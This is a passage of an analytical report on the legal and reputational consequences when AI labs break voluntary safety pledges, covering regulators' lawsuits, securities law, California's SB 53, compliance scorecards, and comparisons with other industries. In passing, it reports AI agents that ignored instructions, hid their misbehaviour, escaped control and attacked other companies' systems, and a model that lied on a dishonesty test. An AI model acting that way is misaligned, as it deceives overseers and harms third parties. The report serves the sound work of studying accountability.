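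The FTC still pursues false claims about AI products. A media company agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices but actually resold email lists. The sellers of a business opportunity called Air AI accepted an $18 million judgment over claims about how much buyers would earn. The recent cases DiResta describes all concern what a customer was buying, whereas a pledge about testing concerns what the developer does before there is anything to buy. In that respect it is more like a privacy promise, which the FTC has long treated as enforceable, but the present commission might not see the pledge that way.

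The FTC's investigation of the labs could show whether the law already reaches broken pledges. When the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, it did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The request for marketing materials suggests the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is considering whether existing liability laws can apply to AI companies (Baker Botts,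 2026, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*).

### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit is the first by a state over the summer's cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

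Part of the second claim concerns OpenAI's public assurances about safety. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls those assurances deceptive because the company was training models that ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies. OpenAI has responded that the lawsuit appears to "single out" one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

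The state's lawyers describe these assurances as statements about how OpenAI was already testing its models. This helps the state because a judge could compare them with the company's records without deciding whether a pledge is binding. It also means the state could win without establishing anything about promises for the future.

The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California wants 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total 400,000 dollars, a small sum for OpenAI.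 If it instead counted each Californian who read a misleading statement, a million readers would bring the penalty to 2.5 billion dollars for each defendant. Courts have some freedom in how they count. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about 302 million dollars in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after counting its misleading communications separately.

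Other states are suing OpenAI over harm to users. Florida's complaint, filed in June 2026, accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe", as the Florida Attorney General's Office puts it in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. The complaint names Altman personally and seeks up to 10,000 dollars per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states had such cases under way by November. These cases are less closely connected to voluntary pledges, because they mostly concern ChatGPT's responses to users.

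Private groups have a harder time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it, but that the Unfair Competition Law still gives it the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property. California's highest court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test with money it spent responding to the misconduct, but not with money spent on the lawsuit. The nonprofit may therefore be allowed to sue, but it claims that OpenAI broke a computer-crime statute, so a victory would do little to establish whether the law reaches broken pledges. OpenAI says the case is "completely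 without merit".

### What investors could claim

Investors can sue a company, even a private one, that misled them when they bought its shares. They usually have to prove that the company made a false statement about something important, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they relied on it and lost money. Two appeal court decisions make this difficult to prove when the statement is a corporate promise to behave well.

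The first, *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), came from the federal appeals court that covers California. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of business ethics after an earlier scandal. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, then resigned when an investigation found that he had broken the code, and the share price fell. The court dismissed the shareholders' case because the code was aspirational, describing how people ought to behave without claiming that everyone did. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York took the same approach to Cigna, a health insurer. The company had said that it had policies for complying with the law, shortly before regulators stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers over serious failures. The court thought these statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

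Specific statements are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, shareholders sued the company over its safety statements, including its published accident rates. A judge let the case go ahead, and the case settled for $265 million. A lab that told investors it had tested every model for a listed danger would be in a legal position closer to Massey's than to Hewlett-Packard's. If the lab said only that it took safety seriously, shareholders who sued would probably lose.

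A lab faces more risk when it first sells shares to the public. It has to publish a prospectus, and people who buy shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company knew it was false. OpenAI was aiming to list in the last quarter of 2026 at a valuation of $1 trillion, according to a May report by IBTimes UK. At that valuation, a one per cent fall in the share price would reduce the company's market value by $10 billion, although only some shareholders could claim. Google, Meta and Nvidia already have public shareholders, so the ordinary rules on misleading investors apply to what they say about safety.

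Securities law also affects how companies describe danger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors that privacy failures could harm its business after it had already discovered one. In 2021 an appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A lab that has already lost control of its agents could face a similar suit if it tells investors only that this might happen. Labs' prospectuses will probably describe the dangers of AI in detail but promise very little about what the company will do about them.

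### Laws that hold a lab to its own framework

California's transparency act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and comes closest to turning pledges into law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks on catastrophic risks and to follow them. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

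SB 53 largely lets each lab write its own safety rules and gives the state the power to enforce them, without setting how safe a model has to be. If a lab makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can therefore still loosen its framework first, as sceptics complain, but it can't legally leave the text in place and ignore it.

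The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group argued that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

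OpenAI had other safeguards. According to its *Cyber Safety*, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. But those measures mainly stop people from misusing a model, and the Midas Project was worried about what the model might do by itself.

OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work by itself for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

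That answer may be sincere, but it shows how a lab could avoid this kind of law. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, then explained it in a document released with the product in question. If a company can do this whenever its framework is unclear, it can get most of the benefit of a revision without announcing one. A court might read the framework as an ordinary reader would, or it might accept the company's reading, but so far no court has had to choose. IBTimes UK describes two claims in California's November lawsuit, one for unfair competition and one for public nuisance.

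Critics raised a similar question in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the model OpenAI had been using internally seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). At that level, the framework requires safeguards to be in place before development continues. Calvin asked OpenAI whether it disputed this, because as an outsider he could not test the model himself.

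### Lawsuits compared with lost trust

| | Legal consequences | Reputational consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start them | A regulator, or someone with a recognised loss | Anyone who notices the breach |
| What they need to show | Usually that the violation is more likely than not | Enough to convince customers, staff or journalists |
| How fast they arrive | Months to start a case, often years to finish it | Often within days |
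| How large they are | From an order with no fine to hundreds of millions of dollars or more | No upper limit, but often small |
| Whether the lab can close the matter | Yes, by settling | No, though people may forget |
| Whether revising the text first avoids them | Usually, for what the lab does afterwards | Only partly |

Critics responded to the Hugging Face attack faster than the law did. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July 2026, and by 25 July critics were accusing the company in print of ignoring its own framework. California took almost four months to sue. But the critics had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish, while the state could demand answers. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges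 it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the company still hadn't answered detailed questions about them. An investigation can therefore damage a lab's reputation even if no court fines it, because it makes people more likely to find out what the lab did.

An attorney general can also sue on behalf of people who have no subscription to cancel, and does not have to show that any of them was a customer.

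The fines in the new AI laws are small compared with what a lab might gain. The hypothetical lab that made $300 million by skipping its tests would owe at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, or one three-hundredth of its gain. A court order to stop selling the model or a claim by shareholders would be a much bigger threat.

Settling can help a lab, because a company that pays and signs an agreement can say the matter is closed, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Its managers may also come to feel that they have paid what they owed, like the parents in Haifa who were fined for picking up their children late. A lab can't reach a settlement like this with people who have simply stopped trusting it.

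### Why legal risk favours vague pledges

Suppose a lab is choosing between three sentences for its website: "We test every new model for biological weapons risk for at least four weeks before release", "We conduct robust safety testing", and "We believe developers should test their models". Outsiders learn the most from the first, but it is also the only one a regulator could easily prove false, so a cautious lawyer would cut it. The third is almost impossible to break because it is only an opinion.

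The accord of September 2026 is written mostly in the third style. The former CFIUS official says any government lawyer would remove "believe" and "should" from an agreement, because nobody could show them to be false. He found "will" only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI law, also objected that the accord gives no way to measure "alignment", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. There is no evidence that fear of lawsuits produced this wording, and the companies may just have wanted to promise little. But the Hewlett-Packard and Cigna decisions would have given their lawyers good reason to approve of it.

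ICLE also worries that companies may tell consumers less if the FTC goes after them for impressions they never meant to give. The big developers already protect themselves with disclaimers, such as OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". A disclaimer like that is true and helps people decide how far to trust an answer. But if a lab replaced its testing policy with a disclaimer, it would be safer in court and outsiders would know less about what it was doing.

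SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires large developers to publish a framework, but a developer can publish a modest one and comply easily, while a competitor with an ambitious framework risks a penalty each time it falls short. For the same reason, it makes legal sense for Anthropic to separate its goals from its commitments. A regulator has little to enforce in goals that the company has labelled "not hard commitments". The company's Risk Reports carry more legal risk, because they contain claims about what its models can do now.

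Vagueness also has disadvantages for a lab. People who notice that it has promised very little should trust it less, and customers can insist on exact terms in a contract. Because the FTC tends to look at the overall impression, a lab can't always defend itself by pointing to a vague word like "robust" if the rest of the page told readers that it tests everything. Regulators could further reduce the incentive to be vague by treating labs that make precise promises and promptly report their own failures more leniently than labs that never said anything a court could check.

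### Rulings that would settle the question

The most informative decision would be a ruling in California's case that OpenAI's statements about its testing were factual claims, that they were likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that this alone broke the law. Every lab that describes its safety practices in public would then have to treat those descriptions as advertising. If the judge instead dismissed that claim because the statements were aspirational, as in Hewlett-Packard, most of the 2023 commitments would look unenforceable too. If the state won only on nuisance or unauthorised access, labs would be more careful about containing their agents, but the legal status of their promises would not change.

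For safety frameworks, the equivalent would be a penalty under SB 53 against a lab that broke its own published text, especially if the lab claimed the text was ambiguous. If a court read the framework as an ordinary reader would and fined the lab even a few thousand dollars, labs would find it much harder to explain away a commitment when they launch a model. An FTC order over a broken safety pledge would also matter, mostly because of what the lab would owe if it broke its word again. A settlement would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI might pay to end a case it expected to win.

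## How often pledges are kept, and what breaking them has cost

No court has yet decided what a lab owes for breaking a safety pledge. Any losses labs have suffered so far for breaking pledges have mostly come from staff leaving, customers cancelling or governments losing trust in them, and these are hard to measure. Checking how often companies keep their pledges is somewhat easier, although the most thorough study relies on what the companies chose to publish.

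### What companies could show for the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 2024 or earlier. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

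Wang and colleagues found that the companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Scores varied as much between promises as between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
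| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

This roughly fits the price view. A company that reports what its models can do is also advertising them, while a programme for catching disloyal employees attracts few customers. But the promises near the bottom are harder to document in public, so some companies may have kept them without saying so.

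Secrecy makes the scores for protecting model weights especially hard to interpret. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company with excellent security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. The scores for marking AI-generated content are misleadingly high. They averaged 92%, but half the companies had no models that produce sound or pictures, and most of those passed by default.

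The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. Individual scores support this. Inflection, a small company, scored 37%, the same as several of the September signatories, while the other six July signatories, all large AI developers, each scored at least 67%. Having the staff to test models and write reports about them probably raised a company's score more than signing early did.

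The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure, which can differ a lot from conduct. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into one week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The study also has no baseline, so the scores can't show how many companies would have tested their models and published the results without having promised anything.

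### Scorecards from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is newer and covers more than the White House commitments. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause.

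Anthropic kept its C+ and its top position from the previous edition, even though it had since dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so one would expect them to penalize a broken safety promise. The grades cover a company's whole record, so better work elsewhere may have offset the dropped promise, but any deduction for it was too small to change Anthropic's overall grade.

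Nobody has produced a similar compliance score for the labs' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. These scores measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. The paper also found that the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them, so an accurate compliance rate may be impossible for outsiders to calculate.

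### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute here means the processing power of the company's chips.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got anything close to the promised 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

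OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It later told US senators that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company. That is hard to check because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. The source said the company could have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The fourth year ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it hasn't missed the target yet, and outsiders would need its internal accounts to prove otherwise.

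The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that May. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who had left in the preceding months, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight departures from that year, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI.

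These departures are the clearest damage to relationships in these cases, but the broken pledge probably caused only part of it. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever's vote, and then taken him back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly, a much broader concern than access to chips. Some of these people would presumably have left even if OpenAI had delivered the 20%.

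Investors don't seem to have minded OpenAI's broken pledges. They valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, well above its valuation at the start of that year, and at $730 billion by early 2026.

OpenAI had also made the problem less likely to come out by requiring departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. If they did criticise it, they could lose shares they had already earned. This was partly why Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. In the price model, though, such an agreement lowers q, the chance that people find out, just as the people who know most are leaving.

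### Google's late report and its promise about weapons

Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports, including the results of safety tests, for significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but didn't publish a short model card (a summary of what a model can do and how the company tested it) until about three weeks later, and a fuller report until the end of April. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. But the public could already use that version, and it was at or near the top of the main public rankings, so the label doesn't seem a good enough reason to wait.

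In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the same release. Google said it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google faced embarrassing headlines, but there is no sign that it lost customers or staff.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, describes a similar dispute from February 2026. Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, and its score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, the model it supposedly ran on, had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that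 the old evaluations applied, then that Google had done additional ones. If the second answer is right, Google kept its promise to test but didn't publish the results. If the embarrassment of 2025 had done Google much harm, it would probably have had a report ready this time.

In 2018, after several thousand employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. It made the change publicly, and nobody has shown that it acted against the list while it was in place.

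Alphabet's share price fell by about 7% the next day, but its quarterly results, also released on 4 February, could easily explain the whole fall. Cloud revenue was lower than investors expected, and planned spending on data centres was much higher.

The reaction among staff was also milder than in 2018. In February 2026 more than 100 Google workers asked the company to limit military uses of Gemini, according to Fortune (2026). Part of the reason may be that staff who objected to military work could no longer avoid it by moving to another leading lab. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on such work between 2024 and 2026. A lab loses less by dropping a promise when the other labs drop it at about the same time.

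### Missed deadlines at xAI, Mistral and Z.ai

A deadline makes a breach much easier to show. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 companies that eventually joined the pledge and 12 that had published a policy.

xAI met the February date with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version in August, about six months late. That version set a limit on dishonesty. xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk may be greater for such a model, since it takes actions by itself. xAI had at least given a number,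 so outsiders could catch the discrepancy within days.

There is little evidence that xAI lost anything. In July 2025, while its full framework was still missing, it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Google and Anthropic won contracts with the same ceiling that day. xAI later fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's ranking and for the first time did not return the institute's survey, which could mean its managers had stopped caring about the ranking.

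According to the institute, Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in July 2026. The institute also told Mistral to publish a full framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. That may be a fair criticism of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't delivered the framework it had promised. Investors put 1.7 billion euros into Mistral in September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

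Part of the explanation may be that few people ever believed these promises, so companies had little trust to lose on this subject. Anthropic got far more criticism for rewriting a detailed framework than Z.ai got for never publishing one, which gives companies a perverse incentive not to publish.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the most expensive case so far, a lab refused to give way. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Negotiations failed over these exclusions, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand,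 according to Fortune (2026).

The contract was a small loss. Anthropic was reportedly taking in nearly $20 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have been about 1% of one year's revenue. The government threatened a much larger loss on 3 March, when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation would let it stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

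Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California found one unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out in public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, concluding that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part (summarised in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing.

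If the California judge is right about the motive, a company that publicly states what it won't do can provoke a powerful customer into punishing it as a warning to others. The theory of audience costs leaves out this effect.

The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from going public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the shares reached $115.10 on the first day and closed at $97.17. The next morning a Pentagon official said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and the shares were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened. They were already falling before he spoke, so the whole drop shouldn't be attributed to him.

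It is unclear whether a pledge made Anthropic hold its position. It may have, since Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had long excluded both uses from its government contracts. By late February the company had also defended that exclusion publicly, and giving way would have damaged its standing with its own staff. But Amodei mostly objected to the uses themselves. He argued, for instance, that current AI systems are not reliable enough to control weapons without people, an argument that does not depend on having made a pledge.

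The timing also suggests that the current views of Anthropic's leaders were a better guide to its behaviour that week than its published commitments. On 24 February the company removed its pledge to pause from its policy because its leaders no longer believed in it, even though the pledge was written and well known. Two days later it refused the Pentagon over the limits on weapons and surveillance, which its leaders still believed in.

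The limits were also narrow. When reporters asked about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI also accepted delays to its own work. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Fortune connects this update to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI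 began giving customers access to Astra on 3 September.

These holds fit the framework's rule for the Critical level. They also go beyond what the labs had publicly said they would do alone, since OpenAI stopped briefly without waiting for competitors. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time.

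But OpenAI may have paused work mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face. The framework may have influenced which work OpenAI paused and what it required before restarting, but only the people who made those decisions would know.

A pause that followed a bad test result, without an incident or outside pressure, would be much better evidence that a pledge can stop a lab. So would records showing that OpenAI's managers wanted to continue until somebody persuaded them to stop by pointing to the framework. OpenAI's later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to the first case because it followed internal tests, but OpenAI made it in the same atmosphere.

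### What other industries have lost

There are only a handful of cases from AI labs, and each has several possible explanations. Economists have studied hundreds of rule violations in older industries, mostly by looking at share prices.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances. They measured how far each company's market value fell as news of the misconduct came out, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Part of each fall only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Another part reflected expected fines and lawsuits. They treated the rest as lost reputation:

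reputational loss = fall in market value − correction of the inflated price − expected legal penalties.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it later lost that dollar, another 36 cents to legal penalties, and $2.71 to lost reputation, about seven and a half times the legal loss. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though the reputational figure is what remained after subtracting the other two losses and so includes anything else that went wrong at the same time, such as managers neglecting the business while they dealt with investigators.

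The results for pollution are very different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) used a similar method to study companies that had broken environmental rules. Their share prices also fell, but by about as much as the fines, damages and clean-up costs would explain, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

The usual explanation is that companies lose reputation mainly when they hurt people they do business with. An investor who learns that a company falsified its accounts has reason to think it will cheat investors again, so she demands a better price or stays away. If a paint factory poisons a river, the businesses that buy from it still get the same paint. The people living by the river are angry, but they aren't customers, so they have no business to take away from the factory.

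Fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so comparing those two studies is a weak test of the explanation. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides a better test because it covers only financial misconduct by British companies. The researchers found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines when companies had harmed customers or investors, but no reputational losses when they had harmed third parties.

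The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to an AI safety pledge, since no law required it. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the 1980s, the American industry association adopted a set of principles on safety and pollution that its members had to endorse. For years, no outsider checked whether members followed the principles, and nobody penalised those who didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than was typical for their line of business and improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

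Later research suggests that the programme did better on accidents than on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated in 2013 that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme. In a separate paper, they estimated that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that protected themselves and their workers, since an explosion can kill employees and close the plant, while emissions mostly affect other people. This evidence isn't conclusive, because members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

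### Who loses when a lab breaks a safety pledge

If the same pattern holds for AI, what a lab loses should depend heavily on whom the pledge protects.

| Pledge | Who is worse off if the lab breaks it | Whether they deal with the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Keep customers' data private | Customers | Yes |
| Give a safety team computing power | The team | Yes, as employees |
| Protect model weights | Investors, whose asset thieves would copy, and the public | Partly |
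| Test for help with biological weapons | Potentially anyone | Mostly not |
| Publish a safety framework | Outside researchers and officials | Mostly not |

In these cases, how much a lab loses by breaking a promise seems to depend on whom it lets down. OpenAI visibly lost staff after letting down one of its own teams, while xAI, Mistral and Z.ai let down outside readers and had no visible losses. If so, labs would lose among the least by breaking the promises that matter most for preventing a catastrophe, because those promises protect nearly everyone rather than a specific group.

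But harm to outsiders can also concern a lab's partners. The attack on Hugging Face hurt a company that was not OpenAI's customer in the affair, yet any business that runs OpenAI's agents on its own network could reasonably ask whether they might attack it too. Businesses might therefore punish a lab more for letting agents escape than for skipping tests for biological weapons risk, even though both mainly endanger outsiders at first.

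A lab's safety researchers are trading partners who also care about outsiders, so safety pledges have some protection that environmental rules didn't have. The strength of that protection is uncertain, because labs can also hire people who don't care about outsiders, and because Google lost no visible number of staff when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

The Pentagon dispute shows that a customer can also punish a lab for keeping its word, a problem that neither the fraud nor the pollution studies raise. The government complained that Claude might refuse to work during a military operation, and the appeals court accepted this as a reasonable concern, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon saw a supplier with firm limits as unreliable. Commercial pressure usually favors keeping a pledge, but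 when the pledge restricts what customers may do, a lab may have to drop it to keep a good reputation with the buyer.

### Data that would settle the question

Now that Anthropic has listed shares, economists could apply Karpoff's method to it directly. They shouldn't expect much from a single case. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's share price typically moves by 3% in a day for reasons unrelated to the news under study. If researchers average n separate breaches, the typical error falls to 3%/√n. To detect an average loss of 1% with reasonable confidence, the loss should be at least twice that error:

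1% ≥ 2 × 3%/√n, so n ≥ 36.

For a company worth $2 trillion, 1% of its value is $20 billion, far more than anyone has shown a broken safety pledge to cost. A loss of $300 million, the amount the lab in the invented example stood to gain, would be 0.015% of the company's value, and researchers would need about 160,000 breaches to detect it in share prices. Share prices could reveal a catastrophic loss of trust, but finding no effect would be almost no evidence about smaller, ordinary losses.

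Staff records would be far more useful. A lab knows how many people on each team resign every month, how many candidates reject its job offers, and the reasons some of them give. If resignations rose after a lab broke a pledge, but not at a similar lab in the same months, that would be good evidence that breaking the pledge had damaged the lab's relationship with its staff. Comparing safety teams with sales teams at the same lab would help separate anger about the pledge from ordinary discontent. Labs have little reason to publish such figures, but researchers could reconstruct some of them from public career profiles.

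Researchers would also need a list of pledges compiled before anyone knew which ones the labs would break. Reporters mostly write about failures, so a collection of news stories makes labs look less reliable than they are. It also misses undiscovered breaches. Independent auditors with access to a lab's records could correct both errors for a sample of promises, including those about weight security that Wang and colleagues couldn't judge from outside.

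The White House accord offers a limited chance to measure what breaking a pledge costs. Six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so outsiders can ask each of them on 1 January who its auditor is. If only one company has no answer, researchers will have a dated breach and five companies for comparison. They could follow hiring, resignations and large customer contracts at all six through 2027. It would be clear what each company had promised, but one late auditor may be too minor a failure to cause resignations.

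## Whether organisations break their word more readily than people

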